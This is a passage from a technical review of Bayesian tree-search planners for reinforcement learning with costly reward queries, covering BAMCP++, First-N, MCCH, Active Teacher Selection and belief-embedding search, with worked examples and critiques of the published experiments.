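The delay also slows the tree's growth. If every node needs 20 rollouts before its actions become available, 200,000 simulations can expand at most 10,000 nodes.

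More rollouts cannot correct a bias that all of them share. If the rollouts in the 15-round bandit ignore the result of the simulated query, the pooled averages converge to 7 with a query and 7.5 without one, so adding rollouts makes the planner more likely to skip the query when it should ask. Delayed expansion can therefore help only if the rollouts also use the query result.

### Episodic rollouts

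The second change lets the rollout use what the simulated agent has learned, which breaks the third step of the circle. Schulze and Evans call these episodic rollouts. As they describe the method, a simulation works as follows:

1. The planner draws an environment and makes a copy of the Q-learner that it has trained on real observations.
2. UCT chooses actions inside the tree. When it chooses a query, the planner trains the copy on the simulated reward.
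3. Beyond the tree, the copy chooses the actions, without further queries.
4. The planner updates the averages in the tree and discards the copy.

A fresh copy is necessary because each simulation has a different environment. An arm that gave high reward in one simulation may give low reward in the next.

In a bandit, training the copy moves an arm's score Q part of the way towards the observed reward r:

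Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

The step size η sets how far the queried arm's score moves. If both arms' scores start at 0.5 and η is 0.5, a simulated success raises the queried arm's score to 0.75 and a failure lowers it to 0.25. These values happen to equal the arm's mean rewards under the updated belief. The update uses r without subtracting c, so the cost of the query does not lower the arm's score.

The copy chooses actions by softmax, also called a Boltzmann distribution. The probability of each action is proportional to

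exp( Q / temperature )

A low temperature makes the copy choose the highest score almost every time, and a high one makes its choices nearly random. The temperature has a large effect on the estimated value of a query. If the copy chooses the better-looking arm in a fraction q of the 14 rounds after the first query, the average return of the simulation is

14 × (0.375 + 0.25q)

Querying matches the 7.5 from never querying only if q is at least 0.64. At a temperature of 1, scores of 0.75 and 0.5 give a q of only 0.56, and the average return is 7.2. At 0.1, the same scores give a q of 0.92 and an average return of 8.5. A rollout that learns from queries can therefore still undervalue them if its choices are too random. Schulze and Evans's pseudocode applies softmax directly to the scores and shows no temperature setting.

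Krueger and colleagues had already used simulated learners to estimate the value of queries. Their Simulated Query Rollout draws environments from the agent's belief and simulates a complete learning agent in each, which follows a rule such as "query every action the first N times". It then chooses the N with the highest average return. The simulated agent uses what it learns, which avoids the circularity, but the method can compare only a small number of rules. BAMCP++ puts a simpler learner inside the tree search, where the decision to query can depend on earlier answers.

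### When does the rollout learn?

Schulze and Evans's pseudocode orders two operations differently from this description. On a queried step, it simulates the entire remaining future, including the rollout, before training the copy on the observed reward. By then, the simulation has no actions left to choose. The next simulation starts with a new copy, so what the old one learned is lost.

A literal implementation of the pseudocode would make BAMCP++'s rollouts ignore simulated queries, as BAMCP's do. The procedure would match the text if it trained the copy before simulating the remaining future. Schulze and Evans presumably used that order in their experiments, since episodic rollouts would otherwise have no effect beyond the switch to softmax.

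The text also says that the copy gradually learns a better policy over repeated episodes of the drawn environment. In the pseudocode, rollouts neither query nor train the copy, so it learns only inside the tree. Early in the search, when the tree is one or two steps deep, the copy can learn from at most one or two simulated rewards. It learns more only as the tree grows and simulations make several queries before the rollout begins.

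Delayed expansion does not appear in the pseudocode either. The procedure runs a rollout only on the first visit to a node and uses UCT from the second visit on. To add the delay, a programmer would replace the test for zero visits with a test for fewer than some chosen number of visits.

Another limitation of the pseudocode in an MDP is that it updates an action's score only when the agent queries that action. Q-learning normally raises an action's score if it leads to a state with high scores. In the pseudocode, if an unqueried action leads to a state where the agent has found a large reward, the action's score doesn't change, even though the agent can see where the action leads without querying it. The rollout may then fail to return to the reward, in which case the planner will underestimate the value of the query that found it. This doesn't matter if the action is unavoidable, because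 the rollout will take it regardless of its score.

### Why the copy learns only from queried rewards

Training the copy on every simulated reward, queried or not, would make the rollouts earn more, but it would also give the agent information it had not paid for. A query would then again appear to have no benefit.

The table shows this for the 15-round bandit. It gives the average return when the simulation makes one pull, with or without a query, and leaves the remaining 14 rounds to the rollout. When the rollout has any information, it always pulls the arm that looks better.

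| What the rollout uses | First pull not queried | First pull queried |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the simulation | 7.5 | 7 |
| The first reward, queried or not | 9.25 | 8.75 |
| The true payout rates of the drawn environment | 10.34 | 9.84 |
| The first reward, only if queried | 7.5 | 8.75 |

In the first three rows, the query looks worse by exactly c, because the rollout uses the same information in both columns. A planner would therefore avoid queries just as strongly if its rollouts had full information as if they had none. The query changes the rollout's information only in the last row, where it looks better by 1.25.

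Guez and colleagues mention rollouts that depend on the drawn environment as a possible refinement, and note that they usually need more computation. In their setting, such rollouts could guide the search towards good actions. But with paid reward queries, a rollout that chose its actions using the drawn reward function would remove the reason to query.

Root sampling requires that the planner not use the drawn environment directly to choose actions. Learning from queried rewards meets this requirement because the copy's scores depend on the environment only through the rewards the simulated agent queried, so a real agent with the same history could calculate the same scores.

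The larger gap in the last row also makes the first comparison much easier, since about 300 returns per action are enough to distinguish 8.75 from 7.5 by three standard errors. This advantage shrinks as the tree grows and UCT finds the option of waiting one round and then querying. The value of starting without a query then rises towards 8.625, and the gap narrows to 0.125 again. With episodic rollouts, the planner can therefore learn quickly that it should query at some point, but choosing between this round and the next remains difficult.

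### The cost, and what happens in the limit

Episodic rollouts are slower because the planner copies and trains a Q-learner in every simulation. For a two-armed bandit the copy contains only two scores, but for an MDP it needs one for every state–action pair. In their bandit tests, Schulze and Evans gave BAMCP and BAMCP++ 200,000 simulations each. Their results therefore compare the methods per simulation and do not count the extra time BAMCP++ needed.

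They compare the approach to AlphaZero, in which a fast neural network guides the tree search. AlphaZero trains its network to predict the results of searches and can reuse it in later ones. But after each simulation, BAMCP++ discards what its copy has learned, since the next environment may have different rewards.

Neither change affects the result with unlimited simulations, because the tree eventually replaces the rollouts, as it does in BAMCP. The returns from earlier rollouts remain in the averages, but their share shrinks towards zero. A fixed delay only postpones each node's expansion. Schulze and Evans conclude that they can change the rollout policy freely without losing the guarantee.

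By the same argument, even using unqueried rewards in rollouts would do no harm in the limit. The rule against using them matters because real searches stop long before the tree is complete. The guarantee also depends on the convergence of UCT, so it is affected by the gap that Shah and colleagues found in the original proof.

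## What the planners did in bandits and small environments

With unlimited simulations, BAMCP and BAMCP++ would make the same Bayes-optimal queries. Schulze and Evans tested them with 200,000 simulations. In a two-armed bandit, BAMCP++ clearly beat BAMCP. In MDPs with up to ten states, where they tested BAMCP++ but not BAMCP, it beat two simpler methods at short horizons, but one of those methods did better when the horizon grew from 30 to 50 episodes.

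### The two-armed bandit

Schulze and Evans used the bandit from the earlier sections, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each arm, c = 0.5, and true success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. They chose the exploration constant by grid search and averaged the returns of 100 runs at each of several horizons up to 40 rounds.

BAMCP's returns were close to those of an agent that picks arms at random. Schulze and Evans found that it almost never queried at T = 30 rounds and queried with low probability at T = 50. It used the answers it got, but it queried too rarely to learn much.

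This is far from the optimal behaviour given by the Bellman equation. At T = 30, a Bayes-optimal agent queries in both of the first two rounds, whatever the first answer is. After a success, a second query increases the expected return when T is at least 24. After a failure, the agent has 29 rounds left and an expected return of 14.5 if it stops querying. If it instead queries the other arm, and queries once more if that fails too, its expected return is 14.59.

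BAMCP++ did much better. At horizons above 15 rounds, its average return was mostly close to Schulze and Evans's benchmark, but it fell below the benchmark at shorter horizons. It did so at T = 12, for example, even though one query would raise the expected return under the prior from 6 to 6.875.

At T = 15, even after 100,000 simulations, the search still wrongly gave a higher value to not querying in the first round. This error is not surprising because, by the estimate in the previous section, a planner needs about 115,000 simulations to distinguish the value of querying now from that of querying one round later, even if it plays perfectly afterwards.

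The exact threshold is T = 6, so for horizons from 6 to about 15 the agent should query, but BAMCP++ is unreliable. An agent that never queries gives up 0.125 at T = 6 and 1.25 at about T = 15.

### What "near-optimal" means in this test

Schulze and Evans call BAMCP++ near-optimal for horizons above 15. They compared it with a policy that knows the better arm, always pulls it and never queries, which earns 0.8T on average over T rounds. For a fairer comparison, they also subtracted the cost of up to three queries, which lowers the benchmark to as little as 0.8T − 1.5. Neither benchmark is the Bayes-optimal return, because both are calculated for a policy that pulls the better arm from the first round, before any learner could know which arm it is.

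For horizons T from 6 to 22, the Bayes-optimal agent queries exactly once on this bandit, and its expected return can be calculated directly. (This calculation is not from Schulze and Evans.) Suppose the agent picks its first arm at random, then stays with it after a success and switches after a failure. Either choice gives it the good arm with probability 0.8, so its expected reward in each remaining round is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The first round's expected reward of 0.5 cancels the query cost of 0.5, so the expected return is 0.68(T − 1).

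| Horizon (T) | Random arm, no query | Bayes-optimal agent | Better arm known, minus three queries | Better arm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.12 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 9.52 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 12.92 | 14.5 | 16 |

At T = 20, the Bayes-optimal agent earns 1.58 less than the three-query benchmark. This can happen because a Bayes-optimal policy is best on average over the prior, but not necessarily for a particular pair of arms. The two arms here differ by 0.6, while two arms drawn from the prior differ by about 0.41 on average, so additional answers help more here than they typically would under the prior. A plan that makes two or three queries, depending on the answers, earns about 13.24 on this bandit at T = 20, although averaged over the prior it earns less than querying once.

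An agent therefore scores higher on this test if it queries slightly too much. The test can show that BAMCP queries far too little, because the difference between 10 and 12.92 is large, but it can't show how close BAMCP++ is to Bayes-optimal. A single run of the one-query policy at T = 20 also has a standard deviation of about 4.9, mostly because the agent sometimes settles on the wrong arm, so the average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.5. That is more than the difference between the one-query policy and the plan with two or three queries, so 100 runs are too few to tell them apart reliably.

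Running the planners and the exact Bayes-optimal policy on the same large sample of bandits from the prior would have fixed both problems. A computer can easily compute that policy for the 40-round bandit.

### Late Fork and Early Fork

In a bandit, every reward can affect a later choice. Schulze and Evans designed two small MDPs to test whether a planner can identify which rewards matter. In both, only one state, the fork, has more than one available action.

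In **Late Fork**, the agent makes a series of forced moves and then picks one of two final actions. It should pay to see the reward only for the final action, because it can't avoid the forced moves.

In **Early Fork**, the agent chooses one of two branches at the start and follows it to the end. The value of each branch is the sum of its rewards, so every reward affects which branch is better. To see each reward once, the agent has to query at every step of two episodes, one per branch. With five steps per episode and a query cost of c = 0.5, the ten queries cost 5 in total.

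The first test used a Late Fork with three states, two of them before the fork. The prior for each reward and the query cost were the same as in the bandit, but here the horizon T counted episodes. In one condition the agent knew where each action led, and in the other it knew only which actions were available in each state. BAMCP++'s average return over 50 runs was close to the highest possible when T was above 17.

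Schulze and Evans also plotted the probability that BAMCP++ would query at each step for T = 20. It was zero at the unavoidable actions and positive at the fork, and they write that the Bayes-optimal agent follows the same pattern. BAMCP++ thus succeeded in finding where to query, with no built-in rule for skipping unavoidable actions.

When the transitions are known, this Late Fork is equivalent to the two-armed bandit with one round per episode, because the forced moves add the same expected reward to every policy and so don't affect any decision. The exact results for the bandit therefore apply: querying is worthwhile when there are at least six episodes, and at T = 20 the best agent queries only once, at the fork in the first episode. BAMCP++ queried with positive probability at the fork in more than one episode, so in some runs it either queried late or queried more than once.

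The forced moves also make the search noisier. Each simulation draws its own success rates for them and includes their rewards in the return. Before any query, all three rewards in an episode have the same prior, so about two-thirds of the variance in a simulated return comes from rewards that are irrelevant to the choice.

### Two simpler rivals

In the larger tests, Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two rules that need no planning over beliefs. They attached each rule to a Q-learner that usually takes the action with the highest score and sometimes explores at random.

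**First-N** queries each state–action pair only on its first N visits. Once the agent has queried a pair N times, it also stops choosing that pair for exploration. N is the only parameter to set.

The **mind-changing cost heuristic** (MCCH) comes from Krueger and colleagues, who designed it for bandits. It compares the price of changing the agent's mind with the benefit. The agent queries only if

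c · m̂ < α · R̂

- m̂ estimates how many queries in a row it would take to bring the second-best arm's mean level with the best arm's.
- R̂ is the reward the agent expects to lose if it commits to its current favourite for all remaining rounds.
- α is a constant that sets how readily the agent queries.

MCCH avoids the mistake of valuing one answer at a time because m̂ counts a whole series of queries. Krueger and colleagues tested it on bandits with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best competing method at either cost, but it was more reliable across the two. On a six-armed bandit with c = 2, it lost slightly less reward than a standard bandit algorithm with a fixed stopping time for queries, and its results depended much less on the choice of constant.

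The version for MDPs is cruder. Schulze and Evans found m̂ hard to estimate without prior knowledge and replaced it with a constant μ. The agent now queries whenever

c · μ < E · (Q_max − V̄)

where E is the number of episodes left, Q_max is an upper bound on what the best possible policy could earn in an episode, and V̄ is the value of the best policy the agent knows. If c = 0.5, μ = 10 and the difference in brackets is 0.5, the agent queries as long as more than ten episodes remain.

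The rule treats all actions alike, so until the agent stops querying, it also pays at unavoidable steps. The agent can also query for too long because Schulze and Evans set Q_max to the total reward possible if every step gave the maximum reward. If even the best policy earns much less than this, the difference stays large after the agent has learned everything useful, so it keeps querying. This may be why MCCH queried far too much in the random MDPs when they did not tune μ carefully.

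### The comparison

Schulze and Evans generated 25 random MDPs, each with five states and three actions. They drew the rewards and transitions from Dirichlet distributions with parameters 0.5 and 0.2, and the agents played for 100 steps. They also used forks of two sizes, run for 30 and 50 episodes. In the table, "Late Fork 4" is the Late Fork with size parameter 4, and the figures in parentheses are standard deviations. The maximum total reward in a fork is 1 per episode.

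| Environment | Episodes | BAMCP++ | First-N | MCCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | – | 60.2 (8.8) | 55.7 (16) | 48.5 (17) |
| Late Fork 4 | 30 | 28.2 (0.7) | 26.1 (2.9) | 25.1 (9.0) |
| Late Fork 5 | 30 | 27.4 (0.2) | 25.6 (2.5) | 25.7 (8.2) |
| Early Fork 4 | 30 | 25.9 (1.9) | 24.5 (2.5) | 22.8 (11) |
| Early Fork 5 | 30 | 23.8 (3.7) | 23.7 (2.5) | 22.8 (10) |
| Late Fork 4 | 50 | 45.2 (0.7) | 46.3 (7.6) | 41.7 (12) |
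| Late Fork 5 | 50 | 43.5 (1.0) | 45.2 (5.3) | 42.1 (13) |
| Early Fork 4 | 50 | 41.2 (3.2) | 43.2 (8.8) | 40.1 (17) |
| Early Fork 5 | 50 | 32.9 (6.9) | 42.9 (5.5) | 39.3 (16) |

BAMCP++ had the highest average return on the random MDPs. Schulze and Evans also ran the methods on these MDPs with many settings and compared return with the number of queries. BAMCP++ got a higher return than the others without querying more, which suggests it made better choices about what to query and where to explore.

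It also led on every fork at 30 episodes, although its lead over First-N on the larger Early Fork was only 0.1. On Late Fork 4 it came within 1.8 of the maximum, less than the price of four queries. Its returns also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on Late Fork 5 at 30 episodes, compared with 2.5 for First-N and 8.2 for MCCH.

At 50 episodes, First-N outperformed BAMCP++ on every fork. The margin was between 1 and 2 on three forks and 10 on Early Fork 5, where MCCH also outperformed BAMCP++.

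### Why First-N overtakes at 50 episodes

The difference between each method's return and the maximum shows what changed:

| Fork | BAMCP++, 30 episodes | BAMCP++, 50 episodes | First-N, 30 episodes | First-N, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork 4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Late Fork 5 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Early Fork 4 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Early Fork 5 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

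First-N loses about the same amount with 50 episodes as with 30, because it buys a fixed number of answers at the start and then mostly uses them. Late Fork 4 has four unavoidable actions and two at the fork, so querying each once costs 3 at either horizon, and the 2 spent on the unavoidable actions is wasted.

BAMCP++'s loss more than doubles on every fork, although the number of episodes grows by only two-thirds, from 30 to 50. Under the agent's own prior, the best policy's average return per episode cannot fall as the horizon grows, because an agent with 50 episodes could behave as if it had 30 and then keep using what it had learned. BAMCP++'s average fell from 0.94 to 0.90 on Late Fork 4 and from 0.79 to 0.66 on Early Fork 5, so its search must have become worse at finding good plans.

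Schulze and Evans blame the fixed number of simulations. The planner had 200,000 simulations per step in both Early Fork 5 with 50 episodes and a Late Fork with 30 episodes. Early Fork 5 has ten states and 250 steps, and its search tree is vastly larger than the Late Fork's.

In the bandit, the variance of a simulated return grows roughly with the square of the number of remaining rounds, because a good or bad arm affects all of them. The loss from querying one round late, however, stays below a fixed limit however long the horizon is. A planner therefore needs roughly (50/30)², or nearly three times, as many simulations at 50 rounds as at 30 to detect a difference of the same size.

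This explanation is plausible, but Schulze and Evans did not confirm it by giving BAMCP++ more simulations on the forks. They report only returns for the forks, not query counts, so the poor result on Early Fork 5 could come from querying too little, querying too much, or failing to use the answers.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Schulze and Evans tuned BAMCP++ and First-N on random MDPs and then kept the same settings for every fork. MCCH performed so badly under that procedure that they tuned it separately for each row of the table. This unequal tuning mostly favoured MCCH, but it still came last or nearly last in most rows, so its weak results are not due to a lack of tuning.

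First-N benefited from the choice of environments, as Schulze and Evans acknowledge. Every reward was 0 or 1, which limits its variance to 0.25, and the best actions were rarely close in value, so one value of N suited nearly every action. If one action's reward had a variance of 1 and another's had a variance of 1,000, the agent would need a thousand times as many observations of the second to estimate its mean equally well, and no single N would suit both. A planner that tracks its uncertainty could in principle adapt, but Schulze and Evans did not test this.

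BAMCP++ had an advantage of its own on the random MDPs, because its prior was the distribution that generated them. Such a prior is rarely available for real problems. BAMCP++ used the same prior on the forks, even though their transitions follow a fixed pattern, so its 30-episode results there suggest that it can still work when the prior doesn't fully match the environment. This mismatch probably didn't cause the decline at 50 episodes, since the agent sees every transition for free and has more time to correct its beliefs.

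A harder problem is that the agents compared with BAMCP++ were Q-learners with no model of the environment and no prior, while BAMCP++ had both. Its lead on the random MDPs may come from planning its queries or just from using a model to act well. A useful control would be an agent with the same model and prior that follows the First-N rule, and Krueger and colleagues had already used one as a baseline in 2016. The comparison also left out BAMCP, so the MDP results do not show how much the two changes in BAMCP++ contributed.

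The lead over First-N on the random MDPs is also statistically weak. If the standard deviations describe the spread across the 25 environments and the two sets of scores are independent, the difference of 4.5 has a standard error of about 3.7. The methods ran on the same environments, so comparing their scores on each one might give a clearer answer, but this can't be done from the published averages. The lead over MCCH is 11.7, or about three standard errors.

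BAMCP++ also needs far more computation than a Q-learner with First-N. It runs 200,000 simulations at each of 250 steps, or 50 million in a single game of Early Fork 5, while the Q-learner only updates a score and checks a counter at each step. The extra computation is cheap compared with a £5,000 query, as in the medical trial, but harder to justify when a query takes only a few seconds of someone's attention.

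### The 2016 heuristics on the chain and long-Y

Krueger and colleagues compared several model-based rules on two environments of length 10, the chain and the long-Y. In the chain, only the far end gives a reward. The long-Y, which resembles the later Late Fork, has a long series of unavoidable states followed by a choice between two states. They ran 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10.

One group of rules estimated, for each state–action pair, how much more the agent would earn if it knew that reward exactly. The rules set the number of queries for the pair in proportion to this value and to the number of remaining episodes, and in inverse proportion to c. They did better on the long-Y because they did not query the unavoidable states. On the chain they queried too much, and a version of Simulated Query Rollout, which picks N by simulating the agent's future, did better. That version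 chose a new N at the start of every episode to suit the time left, which First-N with a fixed N cannot do. On the chain with c = 10, never querying did remarkably well.

Krueger and colleagues caution that their evaluation was not rigorous. They estimated performance from a single sampled environment each time, and they set the baselines' query counts by hand using earlier experiments. Still, a different rule did best in each environment, and the same was true of the forks and random MDPs two years later.

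### Later tests

Schulze returned to the problem in a doctoral thesis, *Towards data-efficient deployment of reinforcement learning systems* (2021), which tested BAMCP on Late Forks with 2 to 10 episodes and known transitions. The prior put almost all its weight on rewards of exactly 0 or 1, so a single query was enough to determine an action's reward. BAMCP still queried inconsistently and sometimes incurred the query cost to see rewards at unavoidable states.

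The exact solution of this problem is short. If the agent queries one action at the fork in the first of H episodes, it expects 0.5 − c there. Afterwards it keeps that action if it paid 1 and otherwise tries the other, which gives 0.75 per episode. The total is

0.5 − c + 0.75(H − 1)

For H = 5 and c = 0.25 this is 3.25, compared with 2.5 for never querying. Waiting until the second episode to query loses only 0.25. Schulze plotted the search's estimates against the true values for up to 25,000 simulations and found two sources of error. At first the estimates fluctuated so much that the search settled on a few actions almost at random. Later, the search consistently underestimated the value of querying, because the random rollouts could not collect enough reward to cover the query cost. A larger exploration constant spread the simulations more evenly but made the value estimates worse overall.

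The thesis also tests delayed tree expansion on its own, which the 2018 experiments did not. The delay made the search divide its simulations more evenly but did not produce optimal querying. When expansion was too slow, the agent almost never queried. This supports the argument in the previous section that averaging more rollouts cannot help if none of them uses the answer. The thesis does not test episodic rollouts, so the evidence that they work still comes from the 2018 comparison, in which BAMCP++ used both changes together.

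Schulze then replaced the random rollouts with neural networks trained on the results of earlier searches, as AlphaZero does. On the smallest Late Fork, with one state before the fork, this planner learned to query in the first episode when there were five episodes. It reached the exact optimum of 3.25 for c = 0.25 and 3 for c = 0.5. With eight episodes it still learned to query once, but too late, and it stayed below the optimal 5.5 and 5.25. The results depended heavily on the settings. Schulze found good settings for each problem separately, but none that worked for all of them, and concluded that both this method and the standard tree search "fall short of expectations".

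This verdict is more pessimistic than the one in 2018, and it comes from one of the same two authors, so it isn't an independent check. No other group appears to have published a peer-reviewed replication of the BAMCP++ results. The closest is an unreviewed blog post about a project at the Technion, an Israeli university, which re-implemented BAMCP++ on the same bandit, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. The project compared it with the knowledge gradient, a method that estimates how much further observations would improve the agent's choice. BAMCP++ queried too little, and its results varied considerably with its settings. Even after a modification to increase querying in early rounds, it collected less reward than the knowledge gradient.

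The blog post counts this as a win for the knowledge gradient, but its measures could also support the opposite conclusion. Its "regret" is the accumulated reward minus the cost of queries, which is the return that an ARL agent is supposed to maximise. The modified BAMCP++ did best on that measure in every setting. The post's text gives neither numerical results nor the number of simulations, so it cannot settle which planner was better. Like Schulze and Evans and the thesis, the post finds that tree search tends to query too little even with only two arms.

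## Other ways to approximate the belief planner

BAMCP++ draws environments from an exact belief, grows a search tree over histories and uses a small learner to estimate the value of the rest of each future. Other planners replace the exact belief with weighted samples, or use neural networks to learn both the belief and the value of the future. Some methods drop planning over beliefs and rely on exploration bonuses or a trained policy. Of the planners below, only Active Teacher Selection was tested on paid reward queries. The others could in principle handle such queries but were tested on other problems.

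### Asking teachers about hidden rewards

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study an agent that can never see its reward and has to ask people which outcomes are better. They call the problem a hidden utility bandit. Pulling an arm produces an item, such as an apple. The agent sees the item and receives its utility without seeing it. Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can ask a teacher to compare two items picked at random. A teacher with reliability β prefers item i to item j with probability

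1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δ))

where Δ is the utility of i minus the utility of j. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β almost always names the better item.

Each teacher may charge a fee, and a question also uses up the round, so the agent loses any fee plus the reward it could have earned from a pull. An ARL agent earns its reward whether or not it queries, so it pays only c. An ARL query also shows the reward itself, while a reliable teacher reveals only which of two items is better.

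Active Teacher Selection treats the problem as a POMDP. The hidden state, which never changes, consists of the items' utilities and each arm's probability of producing each item. The agent keeps a belief over a grid of possible states and uses POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) to plan.

POMCPOW limits how many observations the search can branch on after an action and raises the limit slowly as visits accumulate. Once a branch point is full, the planner sends a simulation down an existing branch, even if the simulated state would have produced a different observation. Root sampling fails in this situation. POMCPOW instead adds the simulated state to the branch's samples, weighted by the probability that this state would produce the branch's observation. The simulation then continues from a state drawn according to these weights, so the samples approximately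 follow Bayes' rule.

### Rollouts that follow the answer

BAMCP queries too rarely because its rollouts don't use simulated answers, and Active Teacher Selection could have had the same problem. Freedman and colleagues compared three rollout policies: choosing at random among all arms and teachers, choosing a random arm, and always pulling the arm with the highest expected utility under the current belief. The last policy earned the most reward. They explain that it gives the most accurate estimates because it most closely resembles what the agent would actually do.

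A small example, not from their paper, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose one arm always gives an apple and the other always gives a banana. One fruit is worth 8 and the other 2, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the better one. The agent can ask a teacher who is always right and charges no fee. The rounds go on indefinitely, each counting 0.99 times as much as the one before. An agent that never asks expects 5 per round, or 500 in total. An agent that asks in the first round earns nothing in that round and 8 in every later one, for a total of 792.

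| What the rollout does after the first action | Return if the agent pulls first | Return if the agent asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an arm or the teacher at random | 335 | 330 |
| Picks an arm at random | 500 | 495 |
| Pulls the best arm under the simulated agent's belief | 500 | 792 |
| Pulls the better arm of the drawn environment | 797 | 792 |

In every row except the third, the question looks worse than a pull by exactly 5, which is the reward of the skipped round. The third row is the only one where the answer changes what the rollout earns.

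The problem in the last row can occur in POMCPOW. A newly added node holds a single sampled state, so a rollout that took its belief from the node's samples would use the true utilities even if the simulated agent had not asked about them. The planner therefore has to calculate the belief from the simulated history. Freedman and colleagues do not specify where the rollout's belief comes from, but the best-arm policy's success suggests that it responds to answers, as BAMCP++'s episodic rollouts do. The policy uses the belief directly, so it doesn't need a learning rate or a temperature, but the belief must take little compute to update.

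### How well Active Teacher Selection performed

The main test uses a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. The items are three types of paper, and each conference has its own mix of types. The teachers are three professors who charge no fee and have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues ran every method 25 times for 1,000 rounds on each of 20 such problems.

Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average discounted reward and learned the utilities most accurately. The main baselines were "naive" agents that pulled arms and asked questions at random for 50, 100 or 200 rounds, estimated the utilities, and then always pulled the arm that looked best. The naive agents that explored for 100 or 200 rounds found the best conference about as often as Active Teacher Selection, but earned less reward because they spent more rounds learning.

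The comparison with the naive agents doesn't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of a better professor, because the naive agents asked only the professor with β = 0.01. If one paper type is worth 8 and another 1, this professor picks the better one only 51.7 per cent of the time, so the answers are almost pure noise, and a naive agent asks at most about 100 questions. Yet Freedman and colleagues report that these agents chose the best conference about twice as often as an agent that picked conferences at random, which is hard to explain when the answers are so noisy. The naive method also can't use the best professor without modification. It calculates the size of a utility difference from how often the professor errs, and if the professor never errs, the formula gives an infinite difference. A fairer baseline would have asked the best professor for a fixed number of rounds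 and then updated a Bayesian belief.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a noisy teacher can sometimes be more informative than a reliable one, because the frequency of its errors shows how far apart two utilities are. This is true in principle, but with their numbers, learning this way would take too long. Suppose the agent needs to know whether one paper type is worth 8 or 6 and can compare it with a type worth 5. The noisy professor prefers the first type 50.75 per cent of the time if it is worth 8 and 50.25 per cent if it is worth 6. Telling these rates apart by two standard errors takes about 40,000 answers.

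Choosing which professor to ask mattered a great deal. In a second version, the agent decided when to ask but got a random professor. It pulled all the arms about equally often and usually failed to find the best one. The test's design partly explains the large gap, because two of the three professors answer more or less at random. When Freedman and colleagues added fees and raised them, the agent asked less often, took longer to find the best arm and earned slightly less.

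The agent asked fewer questions than the naive agents at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout the 1,000 rounds. This would be a mistake in an ARL bandit, where a Bayes-optimal agent makes all its queries first. Late questions can be worthwhile in a hidden utility bandit, however, because each pull teaches the agent more about which items an arm produces, and a comparison that seemed irrelevant may become important. Search errors would also produce late questions, and Freedman and colleagues had no exact solution they could use to distinguish these from the worthwhile ones.

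Their second test models a vaccine trial. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, with average utilities of 7.5, 5.75 and 5. The teachers are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, with fees of 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31. (The paper describes multiplying dollar prices by 0.05, but these fees match a factor of 0.005.) Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine with few tests, but an agent that chose arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more.

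Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of testing. Most of that is the reward lost by skipping a pull, about 6 on average, while the fee for a PCR test is only 0.31. With the discount factor of 0.99 from their other test, spending the first 20 rounds on PCR tests would cancel the benefit of giving the best vaccine from then on. They count finding the best vaccine as a second goal of the trial, but the agent's objective includes only the discounted reward. The random agent did better by that objective here, although a single problem cannot show which method is better on average under the prior.

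Two of the supporting results are weaker than they appear. Freedman and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of questions needed to learn the utilities with confidence κ:

r(1 − p) / (pκ)

Here r is the number of correct answers required and p is the worst-case probability of a correct answer. The bound falls as κ rises, which would mean that greater confidence takes fewer questions. The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, which supports a bound on the number of wrong answers with 1 − κ in place of κ.

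They also propose estimating each teacher's reliability from its answers. They call the method accurate because its mean squared error was 0.061 for two teachers with β = 0.01 and β = 1. But they rescaled the estimates so that the larger one was always 1, so nearly all the error is in the estimate for the weaker teacher. That estimate was typically off by at least 0.25, many times the true value.

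### Learning the belief and the value of the future

Active Teacher Selection works with a belief over a small grid of possible states. In larger problems, sampled states are a poor substitute for an exact belief, because repeated resampling leaves copies of only a few distinct states. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, store a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, at each node of the tree. To add a node, the planner:

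1. generates fresh sample states from the parent's embedding with a neural network,
2. moves each sample forward under the chosen action,
3. weights it by the probability of the observation, and
4. compresses the weighted samples into a new embedding with another network.

A value network then estimates the leaf's value from the embedding, so the search needs no rollouts.

An earlier learned planner, BetaZero, gave its networks only the mean and standard deviation of each hidden variable. Solinas and colleagues use an example with two cells to explain why this loses information, and the example carries over to ARL. Suppose there are two arms, and each has probability 1/2 of paying 1 in every round and probability 1/2 of paying 0 in every round. In one problem exactly one arm pays 1, and in the other both arms pay the same amount, but the means and standard deviations are identical. With ten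 rounds and c = 0.5, querying once in the first problem raises the expected return from 5 to 9, because the answer identifies the arm that pays 1. In the second problem, the answer can't help choose between the arms, so querying once lowers the expected return from 5 to 4.5. A network given only the means and standard deviations would have to assign the query the same value in both problems.

Solinas and colleagues tested their planner on problems without paid reward queries. In the largest version of RockSample, where a rover must find out which of 20 rocks are worth collecting, it earned 14.97, compared with 11.30 for BetaZero and 4.33 for POMCPOW, which ran without a rollout heuristic. On a problem with a one-dimensional belief, where a mean and a standard deviation capture most of the relevant information, BetaZero earned more, 14.43 to 13.01.

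In each round of simulations, their search also tries every root action from the same sampled state and with the same random numbers. This removes much of the noise from the comparison between actions, which would help with paid queries.

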